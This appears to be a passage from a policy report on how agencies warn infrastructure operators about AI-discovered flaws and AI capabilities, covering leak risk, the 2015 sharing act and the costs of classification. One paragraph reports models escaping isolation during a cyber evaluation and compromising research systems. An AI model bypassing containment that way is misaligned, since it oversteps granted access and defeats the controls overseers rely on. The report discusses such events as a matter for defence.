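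Automated Indicator Sharing, CISA's service for exchanging threat indicators between computers, shows that outputs can be misleading. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general has audited the service several times.

In 2020 the service had 304 participants, including companies, federal agencies and foreign governments, and shared about 12 million indicators and defensive measures. But DHS OIG (2022) found that CISA had made only limited progress on the quality of the information during this period. Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system* quoted the auditors' finding that the information was "not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats".

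Participation then collapsed. By 2022 there were 135 participants, and the volume of sharing had fallen by 93%. The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report* covered the 2024 audit, which gave several reasons:

- One federal agency, which the auditors didn't name, had supplied most of the indicators and stopped because of security concerns about moving data into the service.
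- CISA had no strategy for recruiting participants or keeping them.
- CISA stopped promoting the service in May 2022 and never explained why. One major organisation discovered it only through its own research.

The auditors couldn't establish what the service cost, because CISA hadn't kept the necessary records.

A year later DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) reported that volume had recovered from about 1 million items in 2023 to more than 10 million in 2024. The increase came largely from one security company that joined in March 2024 and supplied 89% of the collection open to all participants. There were 105 participants, still about a third of the peak. CISA put the running cost at $1 million a month, or more than $110,000 a year for each participant.

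| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

Judged by the last column alone, the service had almost returned to its best year. The auditors asked 135 participants what they thought of it, and only ten replied, all of whom found it useful. Neither CISA nor the auditors have published how many attacks the indicators helped to stop, which is the number needed to justify the expense.

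This government channel lost more than half its users between 2020 and 2021 without a public explanation. The decline doesn't prove that sharing indicators is useless, since commercial services do it profitably. A channel for capability warnings would be at greater risk of losing users, because it might go months without anything to send.

### Why a willing operator may not act

Many operators who read a warning and agree with it still can't do what it recommends. Industrial controllers often stay in service for 20 years or more, and manufacturers stop updating some of them while they are still in use. The NCSC calls this kind of backlog "technical debt", the result of choosing short-term gains over products that last. A utility whose controller no longer gets updates can only replace it or shield it from the rest of the network.

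Even when an update exists, installing it may mean stopping the equipment. Operators schedule this work for maintenance windows, which for some power stations come only once a year. An operator that learns of a flaw in May, a month after its annual window, will either run the station with the flaw for 11 months or pay for an extra shutdown.

Operators also have reason to fear that an update will break their systems. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, which grounded flights and forced hospitals to postpone treatment. Large banks test updates on a copy of their systems first, but few small water utilities have such a copy. Some equipment makers also withdraw support from customers who install updates that the makers haven't approved.

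As Sabin reported, many operators are also short of staff and money. The person who reads the warning may be the one who repairs the pumps. Some utilities have outsourced their computer systems entirely, so that person can only forward the email to the contractor and hope they act on it.

Some defences avoid these obstacles. An operator can disconnect a controller from the internet, or put it behind a private network that requires a login, without touching the controller's software. Either step would have stopped most of the attacks on water utilities in July, and protects against flaws nobody has found yet. This protection matters more as models improve. In September 2026, *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude could help attackers plan attacks on the kind of controllers that water utilities use.

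### The outages of November 2026

Failures between 11 and 17 November gave cautious operators another argument. Outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The government and the companies told the Associated Press that they had no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the outages.

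Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, linked outages at banks, technology companies and airlines to the rush to install updates, Greig and Smalley reported. He told Fox Business on 17 November that institutions were patching "on a much larger scale" because of newly identified flaws, and that some systems were "not coming back as expected" afterwards. He said systems failed when they had to hand work to other systems that had also changed.

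The evidence for his explanation is strongest for the NSA, because Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies and attributed the NSA's outage to patching. Microsoft said AI hadn't caused its failure, and most of the other organisations gave no detailed account. The rush to fix flaws that AI had found therefore probably caused at least one serious outage, but the evidence doesn't show that it caused the whole series.

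This one case matters because the NSA has more security expertise than any water utility and had used Mythos since the spring. If it can knock its own systems offline by patching in a hurry, a utility manager is sensible to wait and test first. Senators Cantwell and Rounds similarly wrote in their letter to Clayton that testing and installing fixes across connected systems can take weeks or months.

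Warnings that push everyone to patch at once could also cause the simultaneous hospital outages that Errol Weiss of Health-ISAC feared. An agency or ISAC could reduce that risk by asking operators to patch in turns, starting with those best equipped to test updates. But the last to patch would stay exposed for longer, and attackers may be able to build an attack from a published update within hours.

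### How the losses multiply

A hypothetical example shows how these obstacles limit a warning's effect. Suppose an agency wants to warn 1,000 operators and its warning reaches 60% of them. If half of those read it, and half of the readers are able to act, then 150 operators can act on the warning.

| Step | Share that gets through | Operators left |
|---|---|---|
| Agency issues the warning | | 1,000 |
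| Operator receives it | 60% | 600 |
| Someone reads it | 50% | 300 |
| Operator can act on it | 50% | 150 |

Only 150 of the 1,000 operators (15%) change anything, although no single step in the chain looks disastrous. If a third of those 150 would have acted anyway, the warning changes what 100 operators do, or 10% of the total. That is close to the 11-percentage-point effect that Li and colleagues measured for their best email.

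By the same calculation, money would do the most good if spent on helping readers act. If the agency reached all 1,000 operators, 250 would act. If it kept the same mailing list but helped every reader to act, for example by paying for engineers, 300 would. Better wording also helps, but it can't do much for people who never receive the message or can't act on it. Organisations that can send people as well as publish warnings are therefore better placed to help. At the moment, these are mostly CISA's regional advisers and the suppliers that already maintain operators' equipment.

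If 150 of 1,000 warned operators act, risk doesn't necessarily fall by 15%. Criminals who scan the whole internet will attack the other 850, and a foreign intelligence service targeting one particular utility is affected only if that utility is among the 150. The benefit is largest if the operators that act are the ones others depend on, so it would make sense for an agency to spend more effort on a regional power supplier than on a small office.

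### What a useful warning would contain

The experiments suggest that a warning should name the operator's own equipment, come from someone the operator knows, and ask for something it can do now. An invented example for a water utility might read:

> A new AI model can take control of the type of pump controller you use if it can reach the controller over the internet. Only vetted customers can use this model today, but we expect anyone to be able to download a similar one by next summer. On Monday our scan found one of your controllers online, connected through a mobile modem at your north pumping station. Please disconnect the modem by Friday. If you need remote access, ask your supplier to put the controller behind a private network with a login. You don't need to update the controller first. You may show this notice to your supplier. To check that it is genuine, call the number on our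 website.

The notice's second paragraph will probably have the most effect, because it saves the reader from having to find the problem. The date by which anyone could have such a model gives a manager a reason to act now, and permission to show the notice to the supplier deals with the outsourcing problem. The recommended action is to disconnect rather than update, so the utility doesn't have to wait for a maintenance window.

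An agency can write this notice only if it knows that the controller belongs to that utility. It could ask utilities to register their equipment, including mobile modems, or ask the phone company to pass the notice on to the account holder. If neither is possible, it can send only a general warning. That warning should still state who can use the model, what the model did and under what conditions, what kind of equipment is at risk, and one action with a deadline. The Zero Energy result, for example, would be more useful to a bank if the warning said that nobody was watching the simulated network.

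### A trial that would settle it

CISA could use its free scanning service, which more than 7,600 organisations had joined by early 2024, to test whether warnings change what operators do. When the next serious capability warning comes, it could send all of them the general version on the same day and divide them at random into three groups. The first group would initially get nothing more. Each organisation in the second would also get a list of its own exposed systems with instructions, and each in the third would get the list and a call from a regional adviser. After a few weeks, CISA would send the first group their lists too.

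CISA would scan all three groups after two days, two weeks and three months, and count how many organisations had removed or protected an exposed system. If the true rates were 10% in the first group and 15% in the second, CISA would need about 690 organisations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, and the service has enough members for that. The adviser's call is the most expensive part. CISA doesn't have enough advisers to call everyone at once, so choosing the first organisations by lottery would be as fair as any other method.

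The trial would also have to count harm, so CISA should ask each organisation whether its changes had caused an outage. A warning that leads 15% of hospitals to patch but breaks a tenth of those hospitals' systems might not be worth sending in that form. Some security firms work for many utilities and would pass the advice from one client to another, so CISA should assign all of a firm's clients to the same group.

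Measuring actual break-ins would be much harder. If 1% of organisations suffered a serious intrusion each year and a good warning halved that, the trial would need about 4,700 organisations in each group to detect the improvement within a year. The service could not fill even two groups of that size. CISA could run the trial for several years or add British organisations through the NCSC's Early Warning service, which has more members. It could count break-ins from the incident reports that American law will soon require and British law may require, provided that organisations file them whichever group they are in.

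## What leaks from the channel

Attackers would most like to read the same notices that operators are most likely to act on, those that name the operators' own exposed equipment. EternalBlue leaked from the NSA's secret store of attack tools, but information also leaks from channels set up to share it. The harm depends on whether what leaks is a flaw, the use of a model, a fact about an operator or a company's secret.

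### Details of a flaw

Since 2008, Microsoft has used its Active Protections Program to tell selected security companies about flaws shortly before it publishes the fixes. The companies use the head start to build defences for their customers, but someone else could use the same details to build an attack.

In July 2025 hackers broke into organisations through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. A researcher had demonstrated the flaws at a hacking contest in May and reported them to Microsoft. Microsoft released a fix on 8 July but later dated the first attempted attacks to 7 July. Dustin Childs of the security company Trend Micro said that programme members had received details in three waves, the last on 7 July. Bloomberg then reported that Microsoft was investigating whether a member had leaked the details.

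Eye Security, a Dutch company, counted more than 400 systems compromised in the attacks, and the victims included the US agency that looks after nuclear weapons. Microsoft blamed three groups based in China, one of which also spread ransomware. But nobody has publicly shown that the attackers learned of the flaws through the programme. Much of the damage might have happened without any leak, because the contest had made it public that SharePoint could be broken, which gave attackers a good reason to look for the flaws themselves. Microsoft's first fix was also incomplete, and the largest wave of break-ins, from 18 July, bypassed it.

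In August Microsoft stopped sending sample attack code to members in countries that make companies report flaws to the government, as China does within 48 hours. Those members now get a written description when the fix comes out. Microsoft declined to say what its inquiry had found. The new limit makes sense even if no member is shown to have leaked anything, because a company under such a law may have no choice about passing the details on. But it leaves that company's customers, some of them outside China, with less protection on the day the fix comes out.

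Gold Eagle will face the same problem when it warns participants about flaws that have no fix yet. It could often tell an operator how to shield a product without describing the flaw. That would still point attackers towards the product, but they would have to find the flaw themselves.

### Access to the model

In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of the harm it could do if misused. Within two weeks of the launch, Bloomberg reported that a group of outsiders was using it. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Fortune (2026). The group had guessed where to find the model from details of Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had taken from Mercor, a startup that supplies AI training. The Next Web added that the members talked in a private online channel about unreleased AI models and showed Bloomberg screenshots and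 a live demonstration.

Bloomberg reported that the group still had access to the model when the story came out but had not used it for cyberattacks. The claim about cyberattacks probably rests largely on the group's own account. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access had gone beyond the supplier's systems. It does not appear to have published the outcome.

Security specialists disagree about how much harm such a group could have done. In June, more than 100 of them wrote to the Trump administration, asking it to lift its order against Anthropic's newer models. They called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into attacks but "not uniquely good", according to the Associated Press. If so, the outsiders gained little they couldn't have got from other models. But the signatories wanted their own tools back, and in April Mythos had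 become the first model to take over AISI's simulated corporate network.

Fairly ordinary access controls can prevent a repeat. A contractor's login should open only what the contractor needs, and knowing a model's address shouldn't be enough to reach it. Selling the model's output inside security products, as Anthropic later did, also helps.

Models have also escaped from tests without human help. In July 2026 OpenAI's models bypassed the controls meant to isolate them during a cyber evaluation, and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) relays both companies' accounts. Constantin's *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (2026) notes that some AI companies disclosed similar escapes only after independent researchers had found them. Any agency or contractor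 that tests a model with its safeguards off therefore needs isolation at least as strong as the developer's, and stronger than OpenAI's was in that evaluation.

### What agencies hold about operators

Agencies collect information about operators to help them, and that information attracts thieves. The FBI exchanges information with people who run or protect infrastructure through a programme called InfraGard. In December 2022 the journalist Brian Krebs reported that a hacker was selling the contact details of more than 80,000 InfraGard members.

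The hacker told Krebs they had applied as the chief executive of a financial company, using that person's real details and an email address the hacker controlled. The FBI approved the application, and the chief executive told Krebs that nobody had called to check. The hacker said they then used a short program to request one record after another from the members' website.

The hacker wanted $50,000 for the list and conceded that it was fairly basic. No one has publicly linked an attack on infrastructure to the list. The account was arguably worth more, because the hacker could write to other members while posing as a chief executive whom the FBI had apparently vetted. Brazilian police arrested a suspect in 2024. A phone call to the applicant's office or a limit on how many records one account can fetch would have stopped the theft.

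In January 2024, intruders used flaws in remote-access equipment made by Ivanti to break into CISA systems that held more sensitive material. CISA took two systems offline. The Record reported that one held assessments of how American infrastructure fits together and the other held the security plans of chemical plants. CISA later told the plants that an intruder had been in the chemical system between 23 and 26 January. It found no evidence that the intruder had copied anything, but it couldn't rule out that they had seen the plans. It advised people to change any password they had also used elsewhere.

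On 19 January, CISA had ordered other federal agencies to protect themselves against the same Ivanti flaws, yet it was breached through them four days later. It was also still holding plans that it no longer had the power to demand, because Congress had let the chemical programme lapse the previous July. Agencies could limit what a breach exposes by setting a date for deleting operators' reports, which would take little effort.

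The newest case is at the Treasury, which manages Gold Eagle. In late November 2026, its Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, which collects banks' reports of suspicious transactions, took some systems offline after an intruder got into part of them. FedScoop noted that the CIA and the FBI had also suffered recent breaches. No public information connects the Treasury breach with Gold Eagle, which receives reports of flaws through a platform at Carnegie Mellon University. The breach still matters to a bank deciding whether to report a flaw, because the bank has to judge how well the Treasury keeps secrets.

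### A company's secrets

AI companies worry that officials will leak what they disclose, but most of the documented leaks about Mythos started with Anthropic or a supplier. Anthropic's own publishing system exposed the draft announcement in March. Seemingly minor details from a supplier about how Anthropic names and places its systems then helped outsiders find the model. A company can reduce that risk by making locations harder to predict and telling suppliers less.

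Government did let out one important fact when Senator Warner disclosed at the June hearing that the NSA had tested Mythos on classified systems. His remark caused no publicly known harm, though it revealed to foreign intelligence services that the systems had flaws. No handling label could have prevented it, since the US Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in official proceedings.

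### What the 2015 sharing act protects

Information can also get out lawfully, through a lawsuit, a regulator or a request for public records. Congress passed the 2015 sharing act largely to ease fears of such disclosure. The act covers companies that voluntarily share "cyber threat indicators" or defensive measures with each other or with the government. A company must first remove personal information unrelated to the threat. The Congressional Research Service report *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) says that recent reviews by inspectors general found no violations of that rule.

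Nobody can sue a private company for sharing or receiving an indicator in the way the act prescribes. Competitors can exchange indicators, and help one another prevent or investigate attacks, without breaking antitrust law. Federal, state and local bodies must withhold the information from public records requests. A company doesn't lose trade secret protection by giving the information to the federal government, and no government may use it to regulate a company's lawful activities, for example by bringing an enforcement action.

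A regulator may still use the information when it writes new cybersecurity rules, and prosecutors may use it in some criminal cases, including computer fraud, espionage and theft of trade secrets. An AI company whose agent had broken into someone else's systems therefore couldn't rely on the act to keep its report away from prosecutors.

A company that emails an indicator to the government normally keeps its protection from lawsuits only if it uses the process run by the Department of Homeland Security. The U.S. Code allows the president to add a second process at another agency after giving Congress 30 days' notice, but not at the Defense Department, "including the National Security Agency". This is awkward for people who want intelligence agencies to control the channel, because in 2015 Congress expected the NSA to receive this information from a civilian department and deliberately kept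 the agency from collecting it directly.

The liability protection also covers only the sharing itself. If criminals steal a bank's customer records through a flaw that the bank had reported, customers can still sue over the weak security. The act also leaves contracts intact, so a company that promised a software maker confidentiality must still keep that promise. It creates no duty to warn anyone or to act on a warning, so an operator can ignore an indicator without breaking this law.

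### Flaws found by AI, and warnings about AI

Whether a piece of news counts as a threat indicator depends on definitions in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* (2024). An indicator is information necessary to describe or identify one of several things, including a security vulnerability, a method of exploiting one, and "any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat". A cybersecurity threat is an action on or through an information system that may lead to an unauthorised attempt to harm it.

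| What a company shares | Does the act cover it? |
|---|---|
| The address of a server that controls malicious software | Yes |
| A flaw that an AI model found in a product | Yes |
| The method the model used to exploit the flaw | Yes |
| News that a model can take over a well-defended network | Doubtful |
| An AI company's plans for releasing the model | No |

The definitions don't depend on who or what found a flaw, so a flaw found by AI qualifies like any other. Official guidance on the act, quoted in Next TV's *DHS Provides Cybersharing Tips Under CISA*, supports this reading. Its examples include a software publisher reporting a flaw in its own product and a researcher reporting a way into an industrial control system.

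Capability warnings are much harder to fit under the act. A model's ability to break into networks is neither an action on a system nor a weakness in one. A lawyer could argue that the ability is an "attribute" of the attacks people will carry out with it, but nobody appears to have tested this in court. A company could attach the techniques the model used, which would be covered, but it would remain unclear whether the forecast itself is covered. The antitrust exemption is a little wider because it also applies to help with preventing a threat. Two AI developers could probably share information on how to defend against a new ability, but an agreement to delay their models would be risky, since the act doesn't permit boycotts or exchanges of competitive plans.

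The Congressional Research Service notes that the act doesn't specifically address AI. Michael Daniel, a former White House cyber coordinator, leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose member companies share intelligence. He told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that he could make a good argument that existing definitions cover much of what AI requires. He would still like Congress to add new ones, such as one for distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model by training another on its answers.

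A developer that sends CISA a capability warning should assume the 2015 act may not protect the warning from disclosure. Other exemptions from public records law, such as those for classified material and confidential business information, could still keep it private. But an agency would have to argue for those exemptions, whereas the 2015 act requires it to withhold the information the act covers.

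### The legal risk for a bank that reports

American Banker published a warning, which Pape covered in July, that reports to Gold Eagle could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits. A flaw is an indicator, and the act forbids regulators to punish a bank based on one, so the risk lies mostly at the limits of that protection.

Gold Eagle fits awkwardly with the act, whose process belongs to Homeland Security, not to the Treasury or Carnegie Mellon. A report to a university might count as sharing between private bodies, which needs no special route. It is less clear when such a report becomes information given to the government and triggers the act's limits on regulators. Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches GOLD EAGLE AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) found it unclear at launch how the government would protect sensitive details of flaws. The Office of the Comptroller of the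 Currency, which supervises national banks, is part of the Treasury, so a national bank would be reporting its weaknesses to its supervisor's parent department.

A report also creates a dated record. Suppose a bank reports a flaw in July, suffers a break-in in September and fixes the flaw in October. The act doesn't stop a customer's lawyer from finding out through ordinary pretrial discovery what the bank knew in July. A supervisor who learns of the flaw during a routine examination can also act on it. The act doesn't change other reporting duties, so a bank must still tell its regulator about a serious incident within 36 hours.

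Staying out of Gold Eagle may also be risky for banks. Consumer Finance Monitor says regulators may eventually treat participation, or at least attention to what the clearinghouse reports, as part of sound risk management. A bank that ignored those reports and was then attacked through a flaw Gold Eagle had listed would probably have to explain that choice to regulators.

Operators have a second, older protection. A 2002 law lets them give Homeland Security "critical infrastructure information", which includes estimates of how vulnerable a system is. The department must keep this information from the public, and nobody may use it directly in a civil lawsuit if the operator submitted it in good faith. The law doesn't expire, but the operator has to send the information to Homeland Security and request protection, so a report that goes only to Gold Eagle might not qualify.

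The White House's AI task force discussed these fears on 12 November. EconoTimes reported that the task force had adopted no new legal protection, although one of its three subcommittees deals with incident reporting.

### An act that keeps expiring

Congress set the 2015 act to expire after ten years. It has been unable to agree on a long renewal and has instead extended the act three times. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026* and *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* (2026) cover the first two extensions, and EconoTimes covers the third.

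| Date | Status of the act |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | Expires |
| 12 November 2025 | Congress revives it until 30 January 2026 |
| 3 February 2026 | After a gap of a few days, Congress extends it to 30 September 2026 |
| 2 September 2026 | Congress extends it to 11 December 2026 |

The February law applied retroactively to the first expiry, according to Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), so companies that kept sharing during the gaps regained their protection, though they couldn't have known at the time that they would.

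Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, is the main obstacle to a long renewal of the information-sharing act. He wants it to forbid officials from pressing social media companies to remove posts. The Record's *Extension of CISA 2015 info-sharing protections passes* (2026) points out that CISA's past work on disinformation, which Paul objects to, has no direct link with the act. The House has put a ten-year renewal in its annual defence bill, but the Senate's version has none. On 1 November, 35 business groups asked the two chambers to keep the House provision, arguing that AI has shortened the time between finding a weakness and attacking it (Starks, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, 2026).

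In December the act was again days from expiring. On 8 December House leaders introduced a bill that would extend the act and fund the government until 19 March 2027 (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*). Democrats take control of the Senate in January, and Senator Maggie Hassan, who has sponsored a ten-year renewal, is expected to lead the committee, so a long renewal looks more likely in 2027 than it did in 2026.

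Evidence on the effects of the lapses is mixed. The Record wrote that the 2025 lapse left federal officials without a full view of threats to infrastructure. Daniel had not seen "too much change" in sharing, but thought the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting or expanding. Both accounts can be true, because the companies in his alliance already had agreements and lawyers who understood them. AI developers and small utilities are mostly newcomers, and they have little reason to start sharing under a law with only a few weeks left.

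### How many to tell

Sending a notice to more organisations lets more of them protect themselves, but it also makes a leak more likely. Suppose a manufacturer needs several weeks to fix a flaw, and an agency meanwhile tells some operators how to shield themselves. Each operator has a 0.5% chance of leaking the details before the fix is ready. If the leaks are independent, so that one operator's leak doesn't change the chance of another's, the chance that none of n operators leaks is 0.995ⁿ.

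If each recipient independently has a 0.5% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is about 18% with 40 recipients (1 − 0.995^40) and about 87% with 400 (1 − 0.995^400).

The independence assumption is probably wrong, because many small operators use the same security firms. If 400 operators shared 40 firms, and leaks came only from the firms at 0.5% each, the chance of at least one leak would again be 18%. Other effects raise the risk. An amber notice can go to a recipient's clients, so 400 recipients may mean thousands of readers, and longer lists tend to include organisations with weaker security.

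Whether the extra risk is worth taking depends on how likely attackers are to find the flaw by themselves. The table gives the average number of operators exposed if 1,000 use the product, everyone who gets the notice protects itself completely, and attackers who learn of the flaw, through a leak or by themselves, can hit everyone else.

| Chance that attackers find the flaw themselves | Nobody told | 40 told | 400 told |
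|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 174 | 519 |
| 50% | 500 | 567 | 560 |
| 90% | 900 | 881 | 592 |

The 174, for example, is an 18.2% chance of a leak multiplied by the 960 operators who weren't told. If attackers would never find the flaw on their own, telling anybody only adds risk. If they will almost certainly find it, telling 400 operators spares about 300 of them on average. AI models that search widely used code are moving many flaws from the top row towards the bottom one, which strengthens the case for telling many operators.

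That case fails if too few recipients act. If only 15% of the 400 shield themselves, the average number exposed in the bottom row would be about 927, slightly worse than telling nobody. An agency that warns widely before a fix exists has to recommend something a small operator can do in an afternoon, such as unplugging a modem.

Shortening the notice period can reduce the risk of a leak as much as notifying fewer people. If the chance of a leak grows in proportion to how long people hold the secret, 400 recipients who hold it for a tenth of the time carry about the same 18% risk as 40 who hold it from the start until the fix. An agency could therefore give several weeks' notice to the few operators needed to test a fix, and a couple of days' notice to everyone else. It could also word each copy slightly differently to trace a leaked copy to its recipient.

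A capability warning doesn't identify a specific flaw, so an attacker gains far less from reading it than from reading a report of an unfixed flaw. Anthropic's draft announcement of Mythos was publicly accessible online in March, and nobody has publicly traced an attack to it. The risk of a leak favours telling only a few organisations about an unfixed flaw, but it gives an agency little reason to keep a capability warning from anyone.

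## What classification costs

Classifying a warning is the strictest way to keep it from leaking, but it means operators get the warning later, and many never get it at all. Auditors have studied this problem for years in the government's reports on foreign hackers. Nobody appears to have audited the secret assessments of AI models that President Trump ordered in June 2026, so the older evidence is the best guide to how much classification will delay or restrict warnings from them.

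The fullest study is *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2023) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO asked 14 federal agencies and seven outside bodies what made it hard to share information about cyber threats. Thirteen of the 21 named limits on sharing classified or sensitive information, ten named late sharing, and nine named information too vague to act on. GAO counted classified information together with unclassified documents that carry handling restrictions, so its figures can't isolate the effect of classification.

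The complaint is old. Route Fifty's *Government, industry fall short in sharing cyber threat data* (2010) covered an earlier GAO survey in which only 27% of 56 industry representatives said they were getting timely and useful warnings to at least a moderate extent.

Inspectors general were more positive in the Intelligence Community OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), which covers 2023 and 2024. They found that departments classified threat indicators properly and generally shared them on time. But they counted sharing as timely if it happened as quickly as was "operationally possible", so a report that waited weeks for release could still count as timely.

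### Delay

In March 2022, the FBI told election officials about attacks on them from the previous October. Members of an industry council told GAO that the information would have been more useful at the time of the attacks. Health officials also said that CISA and the FBI could take weeks to tell them about an incident in their sector.

GAO did not establish that classification caused these delays. CyberScoop's *Age-old problems to sharing cyber threat info remain, IG report finds* gives another reason, citing Justice Department and Pentagon officials who said some organizations withhold information because releasing it could endanger an ongoing operation. A police force would sometimes do the same with unclassified information.

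Before a secret report can be shared more widely, someone has to get a releasable version, called a tearline, approved. The rules allow a week for a routine tearline, but a report often combines material from several agencies or allied governments, and each of them can object to releasing its part.

### Too few people with clearances

A federal official must nominate an operator for a clearance, so a utility manager whom no federal official has met is unlikely to get one. CISA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2023) sets out the procedure for people outside the federal government. The candidate must sit on a sector council or have a job protecting infrastructure, and must need the information. After the nomination, a senior official must approve it and CISA's security office must check it before the background investigation starts. CISA expected about 550 requests a year, down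 from 660.

The inspectors general counted how many clearances each department authorised so that it could share threat information with private companies:

| Department | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security | 256 | 396 |
| FBI | 12 | 19 (7 still under investigation) |
| Defense, Treasury, Commerce | None | None |

Homeland Security's total for the two years is 652 clearances, spread over 16 sectors. Wright (2026), a researcher at Idaho National Laboratory, told Congress that the United States has about 170,000 public water and wastewater systems. If all 652 clearances had gone to different water systems, they would have covered about 0.4% of them. The true picture is somewhat better because other operators already held clearances from earlier years, but the inspectors general didn't publish how many.

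The zeros matter in deciding who should relay warnings about AI. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, shared no classified threat indicators with private companies in those two years. Neither did the Treasury, which now manages Gold Eagle.

Those who are nominated wait a long time. According to ClearanceJobs, a news site for people with clearances, the average wait in 2026 was 197 days for Secret and 243 for Top Secret. More than half of that time was spent deciding cases after the investigations had finished. The figures cover defence contractors, whose applications go through a different office from CISA's, so they are only a rough guide for utilities. GAO (2025) found that more than 60% of the clearance data it reviewed was unreliable.

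In ISOO's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026), officials reported a backlog of about 12,000 cases awaiting a decision. They also said that 98% of applications end in approval, so most people in the queue are likely to be approved.

If a federal official had nominated a utility engineer for a clearance on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Mythos, average processing times would have meant a Secret clearance on 21 October or a Top Secret one on 6 December. By October, Anthropic was putting the newer Mythos 5 into commercial security products. AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow about 2.6-fold during the wait for a Secret clearance.

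The cleared engineer also needs an approved place to read the document. An industry representative at the same meeting said accrediting a company's own secure facility takes 12 to 18 months. Most operators would instead have to visit a government office, and a rural manager may lose a working day to each briefing.

### Cleared people who can't tell the engineers

Transportation officials told GAO that only operators with cleared staff can attend agencies' classified briefings. Those who attend may not share what they heard with colleagues who lack clearances.

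A power company's head of security might learn in a classified briefing that a foreign group can take over a particular make of relay, a device that protects power lines. The engineer who looks after the relays has no clearance, so the head of security can tell the engineer to disconnect them from the network but can't explain why. The engineer may reasonably object that this would leave the control room unable to monitor the lines. The head of security also can't be sure which harmless-sounding details would expose the source, so the safe course is to repeat the usual advice to patch faster.

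Intelligence reports usually hide the names of American companies to protect their privacy. The Transportation Security Administration, which oversees pipelines as well as airports, told GAO that it had trouble getting those names revealed. It could therefore read that hackers were targeting a company in its sector without knowing which company to warn.

### Advice with the substance removed

An agency can release a warning quickly by cutting everything sensitive, but the cuts can remove what makes it useful. In December 2016, Homeland Security and the FBI published a report on Russian hacking with a long list of internet addresses to look out for. The report gave little information about what each address had been used for or how sure the agencies were. Many of the addresses belonged to services that ordinary people use.

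Burlington Electric, a Vermont utility, searched its computers and found that a laptop had contacted one of the addresses. The *Washington Post* reported that Russian hackers had got into the American electricity grid. The laptop wasn't connected to the grid, the traffic was probably innocent, and the newspaper had to correct its story. If each address had come with a sentence of context, the utility could have recognized the false alarm itself.

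Operators don't usually ask how an agency learned of a threat. Daily Energy Insider's *Energy grid experts see need for more information sharing with government* quotes Jim Robb, who runs the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid: "We don't need to know the origins." Operators need to know the symptoms to look for and the remedy, and an agency can often release both without revealing how it found out.

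Making a warning public doesn't by itself make it usable, though. Morley (2022), speaking for an association of water utilities, praised CISA's Shields Up, a public campaign about the risk of Russian cyberattacks during the war in Ukraine. But he said many public advisories are too technical for utilities with no security specialist.

### Claims that nobody outside can check

Outside researchers found the faults in the 2016 list within days, because anyone could look up the addresses. A secret list with the same faults would have caused fewer false alarms, but its few readers would have been less likely to notice the faults.

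The conflicting accounts of how Mythos fared against the government's classified systems are a recent example. A bank trying to judge the threat has to choose between two secondhand reports of a test it can't see. With AISI's Zero Energy result, by contrast, a sceptical reader can find out that no human defender was watching the network and give the finding less weight.

### The law against over-classification

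Congress passed the *Reducing Over-Classification Act* (2010) to reduce unnecessary secrecy. The Act cites the 9/11 Commission's conclusion that security requirements "nurture over-classification". It required Homeland Security to write a strategy for preventing over-classification, and created a position for an officer to help states and companies handle classified information, challenge its markings and apply for clearances. It also required each department's inspector general to review how well the department classified its documents.

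The first review to appear, DHS OIG's *Reducing Over-classification of DHS' National Security Information* (2013), judged the Department of Homeland Security's programme strong. Of the 372 documents the auditors examined, 59 (16%) had errors, such as wrong markings or missing sources, some of them caused by outdated software. The auditors warned that such errors could keep documents from people who should see them, or send them to people without clearances. The Justice Department's inspector general also found some documents wrongly marked as classified, but no sign of widespread misclassification.

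These results don't fit well with what operators told GAO before and after the Act. *Inspector General Classification Reviews Due in September* (Federation of American Scientists, 2013) offers an explanation. Deciding what to classify is a matter of judgement, so deciding whether something is over-classified is too. An auditor can see that a page lacks a date or a source, but can't easily prove that publishing it would have done no harm. The reviews mostly checked whether officials had filled in the markings correctly.

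Federal rules tell officials not to classify information if they have significant doubt that it needs classifying, and to choose the lower level if they have significant doubt about the level. But an official who releases too much may be investigated, while one who classifies too much rarely faces consequences. The Act did little to change those incentives.

### Tearlines and one-day read-ins

The Treasury uses a version of the tearline. One of its offices rewrites intelligence about threats to banks at an unclassified level, has the Treasury's intelligence staff verify the result, and sends it to financial companies. Banks can load this information into their own systems, which is probably why the department could do without security clearances for them.

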